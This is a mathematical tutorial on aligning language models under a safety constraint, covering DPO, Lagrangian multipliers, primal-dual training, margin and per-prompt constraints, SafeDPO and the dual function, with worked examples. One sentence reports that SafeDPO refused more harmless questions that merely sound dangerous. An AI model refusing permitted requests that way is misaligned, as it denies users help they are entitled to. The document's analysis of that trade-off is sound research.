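# Solving safety-constrained language model alignment through a one-variable dual problem

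## Training for reward under a safety constraint

A language model trained only to predict text will give harmful answers as well as useful ones. Developers correct this in a later stage, called alignment, by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model toward the ones they prefer. People can judge answers by helpfulness or by safety, and the two judgments often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safer than a complete, well-organized reply but less helpful.

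The obvious way to train for both helpfulness and safety is to score every answer on each, multiply the safety score by a weight, and train for the sum of the two. The weight determines how safe the model becomes, but nobody can predict the safety level from the weight before training. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters at several values of this weight. They measured the average reward (helpfulness, higher is better) and average cost (harmfulness, lower is better) of its answers to 2,000 test prompts.

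| Weight on safety | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| 0 | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

The requirement was an average cost of at most 0. A weight of 0 misses it badly, while a weight of 1 gives up reward for more safety than required. A search found the weight of 0.4, which just meets the requirement.

Under a safety constraint, the developer specifies how safe the model must be on average, then solves for the weight on safety instead of choosing it. The usual method is to adjust the weight repeatedly while training and retraining the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* how to find the weight before training, by minimizing a function of one variable.

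### Preference data and scores

Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a pretrained model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For each prompt $x$, it gives a probability distribution over responses $y$. Any mapping from prompts to such distributions is called a policy, $\pi$, and alignment is a search for a better policy than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The training data consists of comparisons, in which the reference model produces two responses to a prompt and an annotator says which is better. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators for two separate rankings, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This made the labels more consistent, with annotators agreeing with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference.

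To turn comparisons into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of the choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit a neural network $r$ that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible, and the result is the reward score. The same fit on the harmlessness comparisons gives a safety score $g(x,y)$, with higher values for safer responses. (Some authors use a cost instead, which is a safety score with its sign reversed.)

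Preference data alone cannot show whether both answers to a prompt are good or both are terrible, because the predicted preference depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves that difference unchanged. Dai and colleagues wanted a cost with a meaningful zero, so they also had annotators label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and they fitted the cost so that zero marked the boundary between the two groups.

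### The best policy for a single reward

Take helpfulness alone first. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and its coefficient $\beta>0$ sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward score is accurate only on text close to the kind developers fitted it on, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

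This problem has an exact solution, and everything later rests on it. No term links one prompt to another, so one can solve it prompt by prompt, as Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, do in a recent statement of the result. For one prompt, moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[r - \beta\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

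The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi_r$ (Gibbs' inequality). So $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy, and the value it reaches is $\beta\ln Z(x)$.

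The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.5 to each of two responses, with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the better response ends up with probability 0.73. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in both *Safe RLHF* and the experiment above, it becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

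The formula does not directly give a usable model, because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response. The older way to obtain $\pi_r$ is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them and makes a limited update to the model.

### From the closed form to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

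$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the two $\beta\ln Z(x)$ terms cancel. The resulting formula expresses human choices in terms of the probabilities that the best policy and the reference model give to each response, without the reward.

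The last step is to put a trainable network $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi_r$ and choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices likely. With $y_+$ for the preferred response and $y_-$ for the other, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)}\Big[\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

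This is direct preference optimization (DPO). It is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each gradient step raises the probability of $y_+$ and lowers that of $y_-$, and the step is larger for pairs the current network ranks in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

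The reward can be written as a log-ratio without loss of generality, because every reward that fits the preferences equals such a log-ratio up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and such terms change neither the preferences nor the best policy. However, the equivalence with the penalized objective assumes ideal conditions, with enough pairs to determine the preferences and a network flexible enough to represent $\pi_r$.

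### The constraint and its multiplier

Now add safety. The constrained problem keeps the penalized objective and requires the average safety score to exceed the reference model's average by a margin $b$. It is convenient to fold the requirement into a slack function, $h(x,y) = g(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b$, where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over prompts and over responses from $\pi$. The problem is then

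$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[h]\ge 0.$$

The classical tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a non-negative weight, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \lambda h] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The constrained problem is equivalent to maximizing $L$ over policies when an opponent picks $\lambda$ after seeing the policy, to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the constraint, the opponent can drive $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. The opponent can do no better than $\lambda=0$ against a policy that meets the constraint, and $L$ then equals the original objective.

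The useful fact is that the order of play does not matter, provided some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. This condition, strict feasibility, is usually easy to satisfy: Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy which refuses anything doubtful will do, however useless it is. The objective is concave in $\pi$ and the constraint is linear, so there is then a value $\lambda^*$ that the opponent can announce in advance, and the best reply to it solves the constrained problem. That best reply has a known form. With $\lambda$ held fixed, $L$ is the single-reward objective with $r+\lambda h$ in place of $r$, so its maximizer is the tilted policy

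$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

None of this holds for a $\lambda$ picked by hand. Every fixed weight gives the best policy for some level of safety, but we only learn that level after training. Wachi and colleagues warn against this shortcut, which they call the "scalarization fallacy".

The multiplier is measured in units of reward per unit of safety, and $\lambda^*$ is the rate at which the best attainable objective falls as the developer raises $b$. If the policy trained for reward alone already meets the requirement, the constraint does not lower the objective and $\lambda^*=0$. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the best policy meets the requirement exactly, since exceeding it would sacrifice reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*,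 call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness" and use it to choose among a model's answers without changing the model's parameters. The multiplier's value depends on the units. Doubling the scale of both the safety score and the margin halves $\lambda^*$, so a weight that worked with one scoring model is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand, with one prompt and two responses. The risky response has reward 1 and slack −0.7, and the safe one has reward 0 and slack 0.3. The reference model gives the risky response with probability 0.3, which makes its average slack zero, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The constraint caps the probability of the risky response at 0.3. Under the tilted policy, the odds of risky to safe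 are $(0.3/0.7)\,e^{(1-\lambda)/0.05}$, so the cap holds with equality at $\lambda^*=1$. The risky response has probability 0.76 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.05 at $\lambda=1.1$. When $\beta$ is small, an error of 0.1 in $\lambda$ can therefore produce a policy that is mostly unsafe or one that almost never takes a permitted risk.

### Finding the multiplier by alternating updates

The natural procedure is to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ iteratively. Each iteration trains the policy for the current $\lambda$, measures the policy's average slack, and then raises $\lambda$ if the slack is negative or lowers it if the slack is positive. Such methods are called primal-dual because the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable.

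Safe RLHF alternates small updates to the model and the multiplier. After each PPO update, it sets $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\lambda_k J_C$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $J_C$ is a running average of the cost, shifted so that the limit is zero. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original. These gains cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new annotations and the later rounds added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

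Dai and colleagues also compared their method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of at least 5 or at most 0.5 improved one goal but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier, with GPT-4 as judge. In theory the fixed weight $\lambda^*$ solves the constrained problem exactly, but a grid of seven values can easily miss it, so the comparison doesn't show that a moving weight is better in itself. Safe RLHF also departs from that problem in its loss, which splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost and then divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. The KL penalty's coefficient relative to reward is therefore $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which rises with $\lambda$ and equals $\beta$ only when $\lambda=1$.

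Constrained DPO, the method behind the table of weights above, fully optimizes the policy in each round before updating $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues relabel their preference pairs according to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, run DPO on the new labels, sample from the resulting model to estimate its average cost, and use that estimate to adjust $\lambda$.

Both methods need a lot of computation because the direction in which to move $\lambda$ depends on the average slack of the policy that is best for the current $\lambda$, and measuring that slack requires training the policy first. Constrained DPO's settings allow up to 3,000 DPO steps per round, followed by four new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, for 15 rounds. That is up to 45,000 training steps and 60,000 generated responses to move $\lambda$ from 0.5 to about 0.4. The runs still fit on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor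 because they trained only a small set of added parameters. Safe RLHF needs less computation per update of $\lambda$, since it takes only a short step with the model each time. But PPO needs new responses from the changing model throughout, plus a reward model and a cost model of the same size to score them, and the slack it measures belongs to a policy that is not yet the best one for the current $\lambda$.

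That lag can make the iterations cycle. While the policy is too unsafe, $\lambda$ keeps rising. By the time the policy catches up, $\lambda$ is too large, and the policy becomes safer than it needs to be. Then $\lambda$ falls, and the policy becomes less safe again. A simple example is a game in which one player picks $x$ to maximize $xy$ and the other picks $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at once, then $x$ becomes $x+\alpha y$ and $y$ becomes $y-\alpha x$. The squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$ at every step, so the players spiral outward however small $\alpha$ is. The guarantees for games of this kind cover the average of all the iterates, but the model put into use is the last one. Constrained DPO avoids this problem by keeping the model from every round and returning the one with the highest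 reward among those that met the limit.

The alignment problem is better behaved than this game because the KL penalty gives the objective curvature in the policy. But the objective has no curvature in $\lambda$, and the standard convergence theorem needs curvature in both. In the two-response example above, Li and colleagues ran plain alternating updates with step sizes of 0.6 and saw lasting oscillation. They also saw plain updates end with worse safety on a 7-billion-parameter model, but there they deliberately provoked instability with a learning rate about five times that of Safe RLHF and a multiplier step more than ten times larger. Cycling is therefore a real risk. The usable models from Safe RLHF suggest that careful tuning can prevent it, but that tuning takes extra work.

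Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that Safe RLHF came without a guaranteed rate of convergence, and they prove rates for two related algorithms. Their proofs cover policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, which no language model has. Li and colleagues study optimistic updates, which correct each step with a prediction of the next gradient. In their experiments, they update the multiplier using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution, the last iterate converges to the solution at a geometric rate. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent, with a radius that depends on the errors in each update.

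Huang and colleagues drop the alternation. The tilted policy has a closed form for every $\lambda$, so they can estimate its average slack from scored responses of the reference model. This lets them find $\lambda^*$ by searching over one number, without training anything. They then train the language model once, with $\lambda^*$ as the fixed weight on safety.

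## What a margin on average safety requires

The safety constraint compares two averages over the same prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\ge\; b.$$

To check this requirement, one runs the new model and the reference model on the same prompts, scores every response with the safety model, and subtracts the reference model's average score from the new model's. The difference must be at least the margin $b$.

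Most earlier methods set an absolute threshold instead, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\ge\bar b$. Huang and colleagues convert this threshold into a margin with $b=\bar b-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues tabulated above, the limit on average cost was 0 and the starting model's average cost was 10.63. If safety is the negative of cost, the reference average is −10.63 and the margin is $0-(-10.63)=10.63$.

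The threshold and the margin allow exactly the same policies as long as the reference model stays the same, but they differ if a developer replaces it. If a new reference model has an average safety score of −2, the threshold of 0 requires raising the average by only 2, while a margin of 10.63 requires raising it to 8.63. A margin alone also does not make a model safe, since a gain of 3 over a reference average of −10 still leaves an average of −7.

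### Why preference data call for a margin

Since comparisons fix a safety score only up to a prompt-dependent term, two developers who fit safety models to the same data may get $g(x,y)$ and $\tilde g(x,y)=g(x,y)+f(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues call such scores equivalent. Under a margin constraint the choice between them makes no difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde g]
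=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]+\mathbb{E}_x[f]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]+\mathbb{E}_x[f]\big)
=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g].$$

Because $f$ does not depend on the response, it has the same average under both policies and cancels. It does not cancel in the threshold form, where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]+\mathbb{E}_x[f]$. If $f$ averages 3, a policy that scores −2 under the first safety model scores 1 under the second. With a threshold of 0, the policy fails under the first model and passes under the second, although its responses are the same and both models predict the same human choices.

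The shift changes the slack $h(x,y)$ by $f(x)-\mathbb{E}_x[f]$. This change is the same for every response to a given prompt, so normalizing the tilted policy cancels it. Both safety models therefore lead to the same multiplier $\lambda^*$ and the same best policy.

Setting a threshold requires information beyond comparisons, such as the safe/unsafe labels used by Dai and colleagues. To include these labels in the fit, they imagine a virtual response with cost 0 for each prompt and treat an "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the real response was more harmful than the virtual one. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same equivalence to learn about thresholds from yes-or-no judgments.

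The resulting zero roughly separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, asked people to grade the safety of responses and found that a cost of 0 fell between the lowest safe grade and the highest unsafe grade. On test data, the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe, but the accuracy of those from the next two rounds was only about 85%.

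Huang and colleagues use one of these cost models, with its sign reversed, as the safety score in their experiments with scoring models. A threshold would also have worked in those experiments. Their preference-only version has no safe/unsafe labels, so only the margin has a definite meaning there.

### Units and negative margins

The margin is in the units of the safety score. If a developer doubles every score, the margin must double too, or the requirement becomes half as strict. The Bradley-Terry model gives the units some meaning, since a lead of 1 point always corresponds to a 73% chance of winning a comparison.

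The mix of prompts matters as much as the scale. If 90% of the prompts are harmless requests for which no response is much safer than any other, an average gain of 1 requires an average gain of about 10 on the remaining tenth. On a set made up entirely of dangerous prompts, the same margin requires an average gain of only 1 per prompt. Margins from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the scoring model, the prompts and the reference model are all the same.

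Huang and colleagues test eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4. A negative margin allows the new model to be less safe than the reference model by a limited amount. This is useful when the reference model is overly cautious and the developer wants to trade some of that caution for helpfulness. In Liu and colleagues' table, training for reward alone raised the average cost from 10.63 to 12.45, a loss of 1.82 points of safety. A margin of −1.4 would have ruled that model out, while a margin of −2 would have allowed it with a multiplier of zero.

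With a negative margin, the reference model meets the constraint with room to spare, so strict feasibility is automatic. A positive margin can be impossible to reach, because reweighting the reference model's responses can raise average safety only up to a limit.

### Averages can hide losses

Two models are trained from the same reference model, and each gives one response per prompt. Model A gains 1 point of safety on every prompt. Model B gains 3 points on 90% of prompts and loses 17 on the other 10%. Its average gain is $0.9\times3-0.1\times17=1$, the same as Model A's.

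| | Gain on 90% of prompts | Gain on the other 10% | Average gain | Chance of being judged safer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Model B | 3 | −17 | 1 | 86% |

Both models satisfy a margin of 1. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each prompt and averages the results. Model B has the higher average because the formula gives a loss of 17 points almost the same win probability as a loss of 5. Checking the average gain against a win rate, as many evaluations do, would therefore not reveal Model B's 17-point loss.

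A model like B can be the best policy under the average constraint. The same multiplier applies to every prompt, so the tilted policy trades reward for safety at the same rate everywhere. A response that is 17 points less safe than an alternative gains probability relative to it whenever its reward is more than $17\lambda$ higher, which is only 1.7 points at $\lambda=0.1$. If harmful answers to some prompts are much more helpful than refusals, the best policy is less safe on those prompts and meets the average constraint by being safer on prompts where that lowers reward only slightly.

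Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their smallest example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, but the second answer is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average cost was below the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint made it no safer, because the constraint was already met and only helpfulness was left to improve.

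### Per-prompt constraints and bans

A per-prompt constraint removes trade-offs between prompts by requiring

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[g(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}[g(x,y)]\;\ge\; b\qquad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

Model A meets this constraint with $b=1$ and Model B does not. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the average constraint with the same margin. Prompt-dependent shifts still cancel, so preference data are enough to define this constraint.

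However, a positive margin on every prompt is usually impossible. All reasonable answers to an arithmetic question are about equally safe, so no policy can make them a point safer. A margin of zero is more practical, and means that the model must not become less safe on any prompt. A constraint on every prompt also requires a separate multiplier for each one. These can be computed for a training set, but a new prompt has no multiplier until someone solves a new problem for it.

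Even a per-prompt constraint allows unsafe responses. If the reference model averages −5 on some prompt, Model A averages −4 there. And an average over responses can hide a rare harmful answer among many safe ones, just as an average over prompts can hide a bad prompt. To exclude this, one has to ban unsafe responses individually:

$$c(x,y)\le 0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every response }y\text{ with }\pi(y\mid x)>0,$$

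where $c$ is the cost, with zero at the boundary between safe and unsafe. Any policy that obeys the ban has an average cost of at most zero, but the two-prompt example shows that the reverse does not hold. The ban needs a meaningful zero, so preferences alone cannot define it.

Peng and colleagues enforce the ban by replacing the cost with $\max(c,0)$, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. The average of this clipped cost is zero only when every response is safe. In each training batch, they penalize unsafe responses for their cost and judge safe ones by reward alone. This method reduced the number of unsafe responses when training started from the model that the average constraint had failed to improve.

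A ban written in this form violates strict feasibility. The clipped cost can never average less than zero, so no policy can keep the average strictly below the limit, and in general no finite multiplier enforces the limit exactly.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, solve the problem with the ban directly. They keep the reward for safe responses and set it to $-\infty$ for unsafe ones. The closed form from the previous section then gives

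$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } c(x,y)\le 0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This policy deletes the unsafe responses and reweights the rest by reward as usual. It exists only if the reference model gives safe responses some minimum probability $\delta>0$ on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, because a refusal is always available.

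Training toward this policy requires only helpfulness preferences and a safe/unsafe label for each response. Under the modified reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, so the preference data can be edited using the labels. If the preferred response is safe, the pair is unchanged. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two are swapped. If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped. The optimum of ordinary DPO on the edited pairs is then the banned-response policy.

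The loss has an optional constant $\Delta$ that increases the required gap in log-probability between a safe response and an unsafe one. It is unrelated to the margin $b$. It does not change the optimum, where unsafe responses have probability zero and the gap is already infinite, but it can help training approach the optimum faster.

The connection with the multiplier is clearest when the infinite penalty is replaced by a finite one, $C$, subtracted from the reward of every unsafe response. The best policy is then the tilted policy for a safety score of −1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, with $C$ as the multiplier. Kim and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe response is at most $\epsilon$ once

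$$C\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose rewards span 10 points, $\beta=0.1$, and at least 1% of the reference model's responses to every prompt are safe. A penalty of $C=11.15$ then keeps unsafe responses to at most 0.1% on every prompt. So the penalty need not be much larger than the range of rewards. A complete ban on unsafe responses is the limit as $C$ goes to infinity.

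In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive SafeDPO's loss from this finite penalty, using $C$ for $\Delta$. They found that a large $C$ made training numerically unstable, so they too swap and discard pairs and keep $C$ moderate.

### The case for each constraint

Dai and colleagues first formulated their goal as requiring every possible response to be safe. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they constrained the average cost instead. To compensate, they added an adjustable constant $d$ to the average cost before comparing it with zero, so a positive $d$ requires the average cost to be below zero. The average constraint needs only one multiplier, which makes the one-variable method of Huang and colleagues possible.

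An average can also take account of how bad a response is. Ji and colleagues distinguish three levels of severity. The lowest is minor harm that a person recovers from without help, and the highest is widespread harm that requires a national or international response. A graded score can separate an insult from instructions for an attack, which a ban treats alike. But the Bradley-Terry fit measures how reliably annotators tell two responses apart, which is a poor guide to the size of the harm. The average constraint treats a loss of 17 points on one prompt as equal to a loss of 1 point on each of 17 prompts, though nothing in the fit ensures that they are equally bad.

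The argument for a ban is that some responses are unacceptable no matter how rare they are or how safe the others are. Kim and colleagues make this case for safety-critical uses, where even small violations can carry significant risk. In practice, the labels limit their guarantee, because a ban on responses labeled unsafe still allows every harmful response that an annotator missed. A language model also gives every response some positive probability, so training can only approach the ban. Another drawback of strictness is that SafeDPO refused more harmless questions that merely sound dangerous than methods with average constraints did.

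Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want a requirement stricter than a limit on average cost but looser than a ban on costly responses. For every level of cost, the new model should exceed it no more often than the reference model does. Model B would fail this test if the reference model's costs were all equal. But the constraint they train with is looser. It compares the two cost distributions quantile by quantile and adds up the improvements, ignoring quantiles that got worse. If the reference model's cost is 0 everywhere, Model A scores 1 on this measure and Model B scores 2.7. The unweighted constraint is therefore easier to satisfy than a margin on the average. Their weighted version can fix this. With all the weight on the costliest tenth of responses, Model A still scores 1 and Model B scores 0.

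A developer can also keep the average constraint and change the score. If an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores 0, the constraint limits how often the model gives unsafe responses, and extra safety on one prompt cannot offset an unsafe response to another. If the allowed rate of unsafe responses is above zero and some policy stays below it, the problem is strictly feasible again, and a single multiplier is enough. However, the score again depends on safe/unsafe labels, and it treats all unsafe responses as equally bad.

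## The dual function in closed form

Searching for $\lambda^*$ requires a function to minimize. For each multiplier $\lambda$, the dual function is the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r+\lambda h]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

The closed form gives this value without a search over policies, from an average over responses of the reference model.

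An example with one prompt and three possible responses is small enough to check by hand. The margin is $b=0.5$ and $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward $r$ | Safety $g$ | Slack $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1.7 |
| Cautious answer | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 |

The reference model's average safety is $0.5(-1)+0.3(1)+0.2(2)=0.2$. The new policy must therefore average at least 0.7, and the slack of each response is its safety score minus 0.7.

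### Substituting the tilted policy

The tilted policy attains this maximum. Written out with its normalizing term, it is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big].$$

To get the maximum value, put this policy back into the Lagrangian. Taking the logarithm of $\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and rearranging gives

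$$r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x).$$

The left side is what a single response contributes to the Lagrangian, namely its combined score minus its share of the KL penalty. The right side does not depend on the response, so under the tilted policy all responses to a prompt contribute the same amount. Averaging over responses therefore changes nothing, and only the average over prompts remains:

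$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\Big].$$

Huang and colleagues minimize this function, in which the policy no longer appears.

In the example, the formula becomes

$$D(\lambda)=\ln\!\big(0.5\,e^{2-1.7\lambda}+0.3\,e^{1+0.3\lambda}+0.2\,e^{1.3\lambda}\big).$$

The next table gives the tilted policy at five values of $\lambda$, with its average slack, the dual function and the policy's own objective (average reward minus KL penalty).

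| $\lambda$ | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Average slack | $D(\lambda)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −1.226 | 1.550 | 1.550 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.654 | 1.068 | 1.395 |
| 0.959 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.000 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.055 | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.579 | 1.090 | 0.221 |

Training for reward alone ($\lambda=0$) gives the full answer 78% of the time and violates the constraint by 1.226. The dual function is lowest at $\lambda^*\approx0.959$, where the constraint holds exactly. At that point each of the three responses contributes 0.919, which is its combined score minus its log-ratio. For the full answer, the combined score is $2-1.7\times0.959=0.370$ and the log-ratio is $\ln(0.289/0.5)=-0.549$, so the contribution is $0.370+0.549=0.919$.

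The logarithm is inside the average over prompts because a policy can change how often each response follows a prompt, but not how often each prompt arrives. Moving the logarithm outside both averages would solve a different problem, in which the policy could also change the distribution of prompts. The resulting value is never lower than the correct one, and it is higher whenever $Z_\lambda(x)$ differs between prompts.

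### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

The calculation above is an instance of a general result, the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula. For a probability distribution $P$ and a bounded function $f$, it states that

$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{f}\big]=\max_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]-D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)\big\},$$

where $Q$ ranges over all distributions. The maximizer is the Gibbs measure, which multiplies $P$ by $e^f$ and normalizes the result. Setting $P=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$ and $f=(r+\lambda h)/\beta$, then multiplying by $\beta$, gives the dual function for one prompt.

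The left side is a kind of soft maximum. Choosing $Q=P$ shows that it is at least the average of $f$ under $P$, and it never exceeds the largest value of $f$. In the example with $\lambda=0$, the average reward under the reference model is 1.3 and the highest reward is 2, and $D(0)=1.550$ falls between them. As $\beta$ shrinks, $D(0)$ approaches 2, because the policy can move to the best response with almost no penalty. $D(0)$ approaches 1.3 as $\beta$ grows, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes too large.

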